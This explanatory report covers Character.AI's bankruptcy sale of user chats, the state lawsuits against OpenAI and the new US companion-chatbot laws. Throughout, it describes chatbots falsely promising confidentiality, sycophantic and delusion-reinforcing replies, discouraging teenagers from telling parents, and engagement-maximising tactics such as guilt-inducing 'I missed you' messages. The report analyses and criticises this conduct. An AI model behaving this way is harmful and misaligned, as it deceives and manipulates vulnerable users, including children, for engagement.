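Many users also had reason to think that their chats were private. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, told the judge about a test of the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters. All five told a researcher that the conversation was confidential. Character.AI could reply that a fictional character's promise is not the company's privacy policy. Such promises may still have made these records more revealing, because promises of confidentiality were also part of the friendly strategy that drew truthful answers in the King's College London experiment.

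Some of the chats may have been evidence in lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The company settled her case and others over harm to teenagers, so no court decided whether its chatbots had caused the harm.

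The company now says that no under-18 accounts, or data associated with them, will go to Smirks and Pangs. This removes the most obviously objectionable part of the sale, but may not remove everything children wrote. The states argue that many children may be recorded as adults because they gave a false age. Other users were children when they wrote some of their chats but are adults now. If a group of users were spread evenly between the ages of 13 and 17 three years ago, three-fifths would be adults today. The company has not said whether it will exclude what such users wrote as children. The states want the court to exclude those chats too.

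### What a buyer could do with the chats

According to Character.AI's announcement, Smirks and Pangs is buying the app to keep it running, and chats will move with it so users can continue where they left off. Neither company has announced plans to use the chats in new ways, so the uses below are possibilities.

A buyer could use the chat histories to train a chatbot to hold people's attention. Chat logs record whether the user wrote again after each reply, and Chai used that label to train its reward model and lengthen conversations. Smirks and Pangs would have years of such labels, along with the models to train. Character.AI says it already trains its models on users' interactions, so such training would extend an existing practice.

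The new owner could use the chat histories to personalise conversations without training a model on them. If Ruth had once told a therapist character that her neighbour was recording her, the owner could give the character that chat as memory. The character might then ask about the recording when she next opened the app, months after she had stopped thinking about it. The owner could also use her old chats to write a message inviting her back.

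The buyer would also receive the advertising data and accounts, and could use chats to choose adverts if the law and its own policy allowed it. It could use risk scores to help protect vulnerable users, or to identify the users most dependent on the app.

The buyer's interest in doing any of this depends partly on how it plans to make money. The cash price equals about three months of Character.AI's recent losses, so the new owner must raise revenue, cut costs or both. The need for revenue could be a reason to keep people talking, but long conversations also cost money to generate, so an owner short of cash might limit free use instead.

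### When a bankrupt company may sell personal data

A privacy policy does not automatically stop a bankrupt company from selling data. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code contains a special rule, which Congress added in 2005, and a court applies it in three steps:

1. It asks whether the company's privacy policy, as it stood on the day of the bankruptcy filing, prohibited the transfer of personal data to outsiders. If not, the special rule does not apply.
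2. If the policy did prohibit such transfers, the court asks whether this particular sale is nevertheless consistent with it. For example, a policy might forbid selling data to advertisers but allow the company to pass it to a new owner of the service.
3. If the sale is inconsistent with the policy, the judge can still approve it after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman and a hearing. The judge must consider the circumstances and conditions of the sale, and must find that nobody has shown that it would break another law.

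A broken promise therefore leads to closer scrutiny of the sale, but a breach of another law can stop it. This helps explain why the states' objection relies so heavily on children's privacy and consumer-protection law.

The ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the judge but cannot veto a sale. Under the Code, the ombudsman can report on the privacy policy, what consumers stand to gain or lose, and alternatives that would reduce the harm.

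The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for an ombudsman on 27 October. It called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous" and suggested that the policy might allow the sale of at least some users' chats (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). At a hearing on 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. He later ordered the appointment, and the Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data-privacy expert. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that she must file her findings before any sale. Her appointment became public on 18 November, which left her 19 days before the 7 December hearing to examine a sale involving more than 21 million accounts.

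Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) reports that the Trustee also asked the company for earlier versions of its policy and an explanation of how it had told users about changes. The bankruptcy rule looks only at the policy in force on the day of the filing. Earlier versions could still matter under consumer-protection law, because a person who joined in 2023 relied on the company's promises at the time.

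Federal children's privacy law applies even in bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General points out that it requires a company to get a parent's verified permission before sharing the personal details of anyone under 13. But the law generally covers services that are aimed at children or whose operators know that a particular user is a child, so it may not protect a ten-year-old who claimed to be 18. It also does not protect anyone aged 13 or over.

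For teenagers and adults, the states rely mainly on their own laws, which they argue bar the sale of users' personal information, particularly chats that are sensitive or that users wrote as minors. They also argue that anyone who takes over the app must provide the safeguards required by consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws. The first argument may be hard to sustain in some states. California's general privacy law, for example, does not treat a transfer as a "sale" when a buyer takes control of a business in bankruptcy, if the buyer continues to handle the data as the law requires.

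### The states' objection and the company's reply

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, reports that these included:

- effective age checks
- the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- no training on chats beyond what users had agreed to
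- advertising opt-outs that apply to a user's whole account, not just one device

The draft contract that the company filed on 5 November contained none of the nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). It offered the assets "as is" and provided that investigations by attorneys general would not count as serious enough to affect the deal.

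The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November covered privacy in more detail but gave users little more protection. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI made statements to the buyer about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but these statements lapsed once the sale closed. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for after the sale. The contract also required a court order that would let the chats move without anyone's further consent, protect the buyer from claims over past conversations, and impose no duties that the buyer had not accepted.

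In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms. They objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy, could refuse users' deletion requests, and could pass the chats to another owner without telling anyone. They also pointed out that the only employee Smirks and Pangs had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, although Character.AI had told the court that it had no ties to the bidder.

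The company mainly argues that its privacy policy already permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). It also says it is not selling user data to "a data buyer", because the purchaser will continue to run the app. The states quote a different line from the policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

That sentence most naturally describes everyday business, such as selling lists of users to data brokers. If the rest of the policy allows a transfer to a new owner, the company may well be right about what its policy permits. But the sentence makes no exception for bankruptcy, and the company listed users' chats among the assets Smirks and Pangs was offering to buy for cash. A user without legal training could reasonably have read the sentence as a promise that the company would never sell their chats.

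The states have a stronger argument when they object to the missing limits. The company's argument depends on the same app holding the same chats for the same purpose, but the November contract did not require the buyer to keep it that way. Character.AI has since said that Smirks and Pangs is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards. If so, a court order requiring the buyer to maintain them should add little burden, and users could rely on it more than on a press release.

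The winning bid has met some of the states' demands, as far as its announced terms show.

| Issue | What the states wanted | Opening contract, November | Position after the auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's backer | Disclosure | Not named | Octave Advisors |
| Minors' data | Left out of any sale | Included | Under-18 accounts and their data left out |
| Adults' sensitive chats | Left out of any sale | Included | Adults' chat histories transfer |
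| Privacy after the sale | Binding conditions | No commitments by the buyer | A general commitment to existing standards |
| Models trained on sensitive data | Left out of any sale | All models included | AI models transfer |

There are also reasons to complete the sale quickly. Each month of delay could cost as much as $9 million, leaving less for creditors, and if no buyer took over, adult users could lose characters and conversations they value. But a quick sale leaves less time for scrutiny. In 2025 the company voluntarily stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and the states worry that a new owner could reverse this.

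### Deleting chats and deleting models

Leaving minors' chats out of the sale does not remove what the models have learned from them. In the opinion article *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. It is not known whether Sewell Setzer's chats are in the models' training data. In a separate suit, Kentucky alleges that the company used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model.

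A simplified model with a single adjustable weight shows why it is difficult to remove a chat's effect after training. The weight starts at 0, and each chat moves it halfway towards a target. A child's chat has a target of 10, so it moves the weight to 5. An adult's chat then has a target of 0, which moves it to 2.5. If the company deletes the child's chat from its records, the weight is still 2.5. Subtracting the 5 that the chat originally added would give −2.5, but a model that had never seen the chat would have a weight of 0. The company cannot simply subtract the original change because later training altered its effect on the weight.

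A real model has billions of weights and learns from an enormous number of chats. The surest way to remove the influence of particular data is to retrain the model from an earlier version that never saw it, or from scratch if no such version exists. Other methods try to make a finished model "unlearn" the data, but it is hard to prove that they have removed all of its influence.

A model trained on chats may memorise passages, including personal details, which someone can sometimes extract with the right prompts. European data-protection authorities have warned about this. The model can also learn general patterns, such as which replies keep a lonely 15-year-old talking. Millions of children's chats might shape these patterns, though any one child's would probably have little effect. A new owner of the model could benefit from what it had learned without receiving any minor's account.

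US regulators have ordered companies to delete models before. In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built with personal information collected from children under 13 through Kurbo's weight-loss programme. The photo app company Everalbum had to destroy models built from users' biometric data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement because it takes away what a company gained from data it should not have used.

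The orders that the attorneys general cite are imperfect precedents. The FTC obtained them in settlements with companies it had accused of breaking the law, but no court has yet found that Character.AI collected or used its training data unlawfully. Destroying its main models could also make the app worthless to a buyer, which would hurt creditors and adults who had agreed to the use of their chats.

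The court might be able to issue a narrower order. Character.AI has assured Smirks and Pangs that its records show the source of each model's training data and the consents that covered it, as Jones reports from the states' filings. If those records are good enough, the court could identify the models trained on minors' chats and require the company to withhold or retrain only those.

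## The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, the day that 39 states set out their conditions for Character.AI's buyer. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was endangering children and adults. They also allege that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. The states still have to prove these allegations.

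### Earlier investigations and lawsuits

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, earn money from engagement and use what people disclose in conversations. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. After sending similar orders to social media companies in December 2020, the FTC did not publish its report until September 2024. State attorneys general had made clear that they would not wait for the federal government to act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

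That December, attorneys general from both parties wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies to demand better safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). They objected to "sycophantic and delusional" replies, which they believed could break state law, according to ContentGrip's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI, Google, and others*. They also asked the companies to separate safety decisions from efforts to raise revenue. For the April 2025 update, this might have meant letting the testers who objected to the model block its release, regardless of the A/B test results.

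Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the company used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model. This is an unusually direct claim about conversation data. Bloomberg Government described the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer-protection, privacy and child-safety laws.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit names five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, and its ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins with the words "Not so" and cites OpenAI's web page on parental controls. According to Quartz (2026), Florida also argues that ChatGPT's tendency to affirm users makes them emotionally dependent and ultimately pressures them into paying for a subscription.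 A/B tests could help settle that point if OpenAI recorded how many users subscribed after receiving a more or less agreeable version.

Eleven days later, 42 attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. According to Tom's Hardware, it covers advertising, engagement and retention strategies, consumer and health data, minors, and sycophancy. These records could show whether OpenAI chose models partly because they got users to return. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

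### What the eight states allege

The eight suits are separate, but the states share lawyers and large passages of their complaints are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, recommended hiring an outside law firm on a contingency fee, which the firm earns only if the state recovers money. All the states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

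The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. They argue that it created a false impression of caution through its largely abandoned non-profit status, an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app. They also dispute that ChatGPT is generally "trustworthy and reliable".

The states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged people to trust it and talk to it for longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Texas, which sued separately on 23 October, similarly alleges that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human emotions "to earn the trust and further engagement of its users", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access*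 (2026).

These claims are about OpenAI's purpose, which a transcript of ChatGPT flattering someone can't prove. Employees' accounts of the April 2025 update are better evidence, but they are also consistent with OpenAI having mistaken users' approval for satisfaction. The states would need records of why OpenAI released particular versions.

Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discouraged them from telling parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If that is right, the chatbot was collecting more information while cutting users off from people who might have disagreed with it. Ruth's sister, for example, was the only person telling her she was imagining the recording.

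The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting and using children's data without proper consent, and of not doing enough to identify which users were children. Bernard and Hendrix report that Montana's suit includes claims under state privacy law. A mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court over children's data the day before the states sued.

The states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, and Iowa also alleges that it encourages paranoia. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, the states connect this to ChatGPT's design by arguing that people come to trust a reassuring chatbot, so its replies influence them more when they are vulnerable. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery in everyday conflicts support part of this argument.

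The evidence in the complaints varies in strength. Whistleblowers and other insiders have indicated that OpenAI should have known about the dangers, and their accounts could show what the company knew when it advertised ChatGPT as safe. In *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, Opsahl (2026) reports that Iowa also cites suits by parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child to commit suicide, and by parents who say it told their son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. Those suits are also allegations. They help establish that OpenAI had received warnings, but not that ChatGPT caused the deaths.

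Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also quoted Altman's recent remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The remark is awkward for OpenAI, but Altman was expressing a view about policy and did not admit to any particular harm.

The states want court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT and better protect users, along with civil penalties and damages. Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026). Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports demands for up to $50,000 per violation and the deletion of user data.

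The size of any penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. At $10,000 per violation, misleading 1,000 users would bring a penalty of $10 million if the court counted one violation per user, or $1 billion if it counted 100,000 misleading replies to those users.

### What the states would have to prove

The suits draw on three legal ideas: deception and unfairness, which come from consumer-protection law, and defective design, which comes mainly from product liability, the law on dangerous goods. The details vary by state, but the usual tests are as follows.

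| Claim | What a state generally has to prove | Company records that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them | Safety tests and staff warnings from before the statement |
| Unfairness | A practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits did not outweigh | Outcomes for users who received different versions |
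| Defective design | The product was unreasonably dangerous, often because a safer design was practical, and this caused an injury | Versions the company rejected, with their safety and retention figures |

Deception is probably the easiest of the three to prove. Under Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act, the attorney general can seek an injunction or refunds without proving that anyone relied on a false claim or lost money because of it. A state could therefore win without showing that OpenAI had trained on anyone's chats, or that a reply had changed anyone's beliefs.

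But the state needs a statement specific enough to be false. A court might dismiss "safe" as vague promotion, especially since OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. If OpenAI had claimed that it tested the April 2025 update for sycophancy before releasing it, that claim would have been specific and untrue. The warning about mistakes may not help OpenAI much. It covers errors such as a wrong date, but not the possibility that ChatGPT may agree with users because people tend to reward agreement.

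OpenAI's statements about engagement are harder to challenge. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI published its promise not to optimise for time spent, and it had already said that it tracks how many people return. To prove the promise false, a state would need evidence that OpenAI had since used session length to train models or choose between them.

An unfairness claim requires more evidence of harm but does not depend on what OpenAI said. Suppose Ruth lived in Iowa and lost her job after weeks of sleepless nights looking for microphones. OpenAI might argue that she could have closed the app, started a new chat or listened to her sister. The state might reply that people can't reasonably avoid a risk they don't know about. A chatbot that learns which users reward flattery might flatter mainly those least likely to notice.

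The court also has to weigh the benefits, and much depends on which ones it counts. ChatGPT as a whole helps hundreds of millions of people with their work and studies, and very few harms would outweigh that. But if the practice in question is training on thumbs-ups, the relevant benefit is only the improvement that thumbs-ups brought. That improvement could be modest, and OpenAI's own experiments might show how large it was.

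Defective design is more prominent in Florida's suit, which pleads negligence and strict liability. Under strict liability, a company can be responsible for a dangerous product even if it took reasonable care. The eight October suits appear to cite the design mainly to support their consumer-protection claims.

The candidate versions of the April 2025 update could be important evidence. If OpenAI rejected one that was just as capable but less sycophantic, a state could argue that the company had a safer design available and chose the riskier one. GPT-5 would be weaker evidence because it came later, and courts often restrict the use of later improvements to prove that an earlier product was defective.

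Memory raises the same issue. If OpenAI had found that ChatGPT's stored notes increased sycophancy, as Bensal and colleagues found with other memory systems, a state could argue that better notes would have been a safer design. The state would still have to show that a note had influenced the replies to a particular person. For that, it would need both the transcript and OpenAI's record of what the model received.

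Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge let Megan Garcia's product liability claims against Character.AI proceed over the app's design, but not over the ideas expressed in its conversations. Under that distinction, a missing age check is clearly part of the design. A tendency to agree with users is harder to classify, because it comes from the model's training but appears only in what the model writes.

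### OpenAI's response and likely defences

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for young people, including parental controls, break reminders and models suited to a user's age. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company told reporters that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity.

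These figures are good evidence that most teenagers don't spend their evenings confiding in ChatGPT, but they are weak evidence about the minority at the centre of the lawsuits. If 99% of teenage users spent 10 minutes a day on it and 1% spent five hours, the average would be only about 13 minutes. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it.

OpenAI is likely to argue that it could not have foreseen what individual users would do, as it already has in a private suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI said it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

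That defence works better in a case about one crime than in a case about a pattern. OpenAI has published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning each week, so it can't easily claim to be unaware that such people use ChatGPT. Unfortunately, relying on the estimate as evidence puts a company that measures harm in a worse legal position than a rival that doesn't, because the rival can more easily plead ignorance.

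**Free speech.** OpenAI could argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies, or its users' right to receive them. The amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so this defence would do little against the deception claims. The defence is stronger against an order that dictates what ChatGPT may write. Texas, for example, wants a court to stop ChatGPT from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). The states could more easily defend orders about age checks or the use of children's data. In Garcia's case, the judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but Character.AI settled before a final ruling.

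Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a social network when a user posts something false. ChatGPT writes its own replies, so to claim this protection OpenAI would have to argue that the replies come from users' prompts or from the people who wrote its training data. That argument seems weak when a user expresses a suspicion and ChatGPT adds a method of surveillance the user never mentioned.

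**Causation.** OpenAI can argue that users were already ill when they turned to ChatGPT. This could seriously weaken claims for damages, which require a link between the product and an injury, but it matters less to a request for an injunction against deceptive advertising. OpenAI's A/B tests may contain the best evidence of whether ChatGPT harmed users, and the states can demand that evidence through a lawsuit.

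**User responsibility.** In November 2025 OpenAI argued in a private suit that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. It may also point out that those terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. Blaming the user is more persuasive when an adult deliberately evaded safeguards than when a child was never asked for proof of age. It is also harder in cases of delusion, where the chatbot allegedly worsened the user's already impaired judgement.

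### What Meta's settlement suggests

In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state that Facebook and Instagram had harmed young people, ending a trial over social media addiction. It agreed to stronger child-safety measures and a payment that Levy puts at $18 billion and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) puts at $16.7 billion.

The settlement shows that states can take a case about engaging design to trial, and that a company may pay a large sum to end it. This does not establish that the states' legal theories were right. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive, embarrassing or risky for its share price.

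The case against OpenAI resembles the one against Meta in its claims about children's data, false assurances and designs that build dependence. It may be stronger in some respects. Meta could argue that other people wrote the posts in its feeds, but OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies. A transcript can also show exactly what ChatGPT told a particular person, whereas it is much harder to reconstruct what someone saw in a feed three years ago.

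The states may find it harder to prove that OpenAI intended to maximise engagement than to prove the same of Meta. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from adverts, so it benefits when people spend more time on its apps. ChatGPT carried no adverts until February 2026, after most of the reported delusional conversations, and heavy use by subscribers costs OpenAI money. The states can still argue that OpenAI wanted growth and that dependent users are more likely to keep paying, though this is a less direct motive than selling attention to advertisers.

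The coalition is also smaller, with eight states suing in October compared with 42 attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta, though the June subpoena shows that many more are interested. Counting Florida and Texas, courts in ten states could now reach different conclusions about similar claims. OpenAI would then have to comply with several sets of orders or, more likely, apply the strictest of them nationwide.

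OpenAI says it wants rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Soon after its settlement, Meta also urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. Both companies have an obvious interest in not being the only one to restrict its product, but they also have a point, because a court order against OpenAI would not stop a user who misses ChatGPT's flattery from finding another chatbot that offers it.

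## California's companion chatbot law and the state laws that followed

Unlike a court order against OpenAI, a statute can cover every companion chatbot available in a state. New York passed the first state law on companion chatbots in 2025. California followed that October with Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), which several other states have used as a model. Neither law limits what a company may do with conversation data. A second California law, signed in September 2026, does limit how companies use that data, and Oregon and Washington have banned some techniques for keeping people talking. All three states apply these rules only to children.

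### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions.

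This definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how a company markets it, so it probably covers ChatGPT and Gemini. *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of California's later bill, treats both as possible companion chatbots. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, along with some video-game characters and voice assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the boundary is uncertain, since a customer who repeatedly uses a company's help bot might be said to have a sustained relationship with it.

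Operators have five main duties:

- **Disclosure.** If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must make clear that it is not.
- **Crisis protocol.** The operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. It must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- **Known minors.** If the operator knows that a user is under 18, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.
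- **Suitability warning.** The operator must warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.
- **Reporting.** From 1 July 2027, the operator must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals it made and what protocols it uses.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

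The break reminder is weak. Character.AI's users typically spent two hours a day on the app, so a child with typical habits would never reach the three hours that trigger it. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) adds that SB 243 does not make clear how long a pause must be to restart the clock.

A company can meet all these duties and still train its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, release whichever version brings more people back, store users' suspicions as memories and choose adverts based on their chats. SB 243 would do almost nothing for Ruth, who suspects her neighbour of recording her, because she knows she is talking to a machine and has not mentioned suicide. Her problem would not appear in the annual reports either, because they count only crisis referrals.

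One earlier draft of the bill would have stopped operators from using unpredictable rewards to encourage engagement, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB243*, and another would have required regular audits by outsiders. The legislature removed both provisions before passing the bill. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after the legislature made substantial changes at the industry's request.

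### New York's law and the wave of 2026

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Operators must also remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Unlike SB 243, the law requires these reminders for adults too and has no separate rules for minors. The state attorney general enforces it, whereas SB 243 relies on private lawsuits.

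According to JCOTS, legislators in 34 states proposed around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July. Most of these laws, including Idaho's and Nebraska's, which take effect on 1 July 2027, require disclosures and crisis protocols like California's. Oregon's and Washington's, which take effect on 1 January 2027, also regulate the techniques chatbots use to hold children's attention.

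Oregon requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from giving minors "variable rewards or affirmations" to reinforce behaviour or maximise engagement. When a minor wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete an account, the companion must not respond with "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment", or otherwise try to arouse guilt or sympathy.

Washington has a longer list of "manipulative engagement techniques". It includes prompting a minor to return "for emotional support or companionship", praising them excessively to prolong use, discouraging breaks, promoting isolation from family or friends, and encouraging the minor to keep things from their parents. It also includes presenting purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship.

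These rules cover some of the tactics companion apps use when users say goodbye better than others. Oregon's rule clearly covers a chatbot that says it needs the user. It may not cover a chatbot that hints the user is about to miss something, because the hint works through curiosity rather than guilt. Such hints prolonged conversations the most in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. Washington's ban on discouraging breaks is more likely to cover them.

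Gluck's comparison of SB 243 with the Oregon and Washington laws lists no limits on using chats to train models or choose adverts. A company could therefore still learn from children's reactions which replies prolong a conversation, as long as its finished product did not give any banned replies.

### Adam's Law

California went further with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose death led to one of the private suits against OpenAI. The bill passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

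Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. If it admits children, only a parent can change these default settings:

- no memory of past conversations in future ones
- no push notifications
- a limit of one hour for a continuous session
- a limit of two hours a day

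For users aged 16 and 17, a company can apparently leave memory on if it has effective safeguards. These include controls that stop memory from being used to "reinforce, recall, or extend" earlier conversations on topics the company has identified as risky. This comes close to describing the loop in which a service saves a user's belief and later repeats it to them. However, the company decides which topics are risky, so the controls might not cover a user's suspicion about a neighbour.

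Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or "suggesting the child needs to return frequently". Another provision covers "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". A June draft had instead defined sycophancy as validating a user with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement. The final wording is easier to apply, because a transcript may be enough to show excessive flattery. But it covers only part of sycophancy, since a chatbot can tell a frightened child that a false suspicion sounds plausible without praising the child.

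The limits on data are the strictest in any of these laws. An operator may not sell a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot, or use personal information from the child's chats to target adverts. It may still show labelled adverts based on the child's age, approximate location, device and any interest in products the child expresses during the session, but it may not use these details to build a profile.

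The data rules in Adam's Law do not mention training. They forbid using a child's information except as necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, protect safety or comply with the law. Training a reward model to predict whether a child will send another message seems hard to justify on those grounds, but a company might argue that training on chats in general helps to maintain the service. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked for an explicit ban on training with children's conversations, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, which would have resolved the question.

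Enforcement of the data rules is also narrower. Families can sue over violations of the rules on crisis protocols, default settings and harmful replies, and over a chatbot that helps place unlawful adverts in a chat. Only public prosecutors can sue over the other data rules, such as the ban on selling a child's information. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. The first independent audits are due by 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which may include many companion app companies, are exempt until 2032.

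The timing leaves two gaps. Adam's Law removes SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so, as written, California will not require break reminders for children until July. The ban on selling children's data begins six months after Character.AI expects to complete its sale.

### One message under three laws

Suppose a companion app called Lantern learns from its chat history that Maya, who is 15, usually writes late at night after arguing with her mother. At 10.55 one evening it sends her a push notification: "I missed you. Did you two make up?" Maya gave her age as 19 when she signed up, but she has often asked Lantern about her tenth-grade homework.

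| Law | If Lantern knows Maya is 15 | If it has only her stated age and her chats | If she were an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, until 30 June 2027 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Washington, from 1 January 2027 | Probably banned | Probably allowed, unless Lantern is directed at minors | Allowed |
| Oregon, from 1 January 2027 | Unclear | Unclear, for the same reasons | Allowed |
| California, from 1 July 2027 | Banned unless a parent has turned on notifications | Lantern must check her age or treat her as a child | Allowed, unless Lantern applies the children's rules to everyone |

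Washington's law fits the message best because the message prompts Maya to return for companionship. But the law protects her only if Lantern is directed at minors or knows that she is one, and the company could cite the age she gave to argue that it didn't know. Oregon's law also applies when an operator has "reason to believe" that a user is a minor, and Maya's homework probably gives Lantern such a reason.

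Oregon's rule about loneliness and guilt applies when a user wants to leave or cut down. If Maya had written that she was trying to use Lantern less, "I missed you" would probably break it. If she had just gone to school, a lawyer would have to argue that the message simulated emotional dependence or was part of a system of rewards. Oregon also defines a companion partly by whether it asks unprompted questions about emotional topics, so the law might not cover an app that sent only "I missed you" and never asked such questions.

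From July 2027, California's default settings turn off all push notifications for children, which avoids most of these arguments. If Maya's mother turned them back on, the wording could still be a problem, because a chatbot that says it misses someone is claiming to have an emotion. Using Maya's arguments to time the message could also break the data rules, since she did not ask for that service.

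The remedies differ too. Oregon allows an injured user to claim at least $1,000 for each violation. In Washington, Maya would have to prove her actual losses, although the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that a court could triple the damages. Under Adam's Law, a claim for emotional harm requires serious emotional distress, which one notification would be unlikely to cause.

### Objections and enforcement

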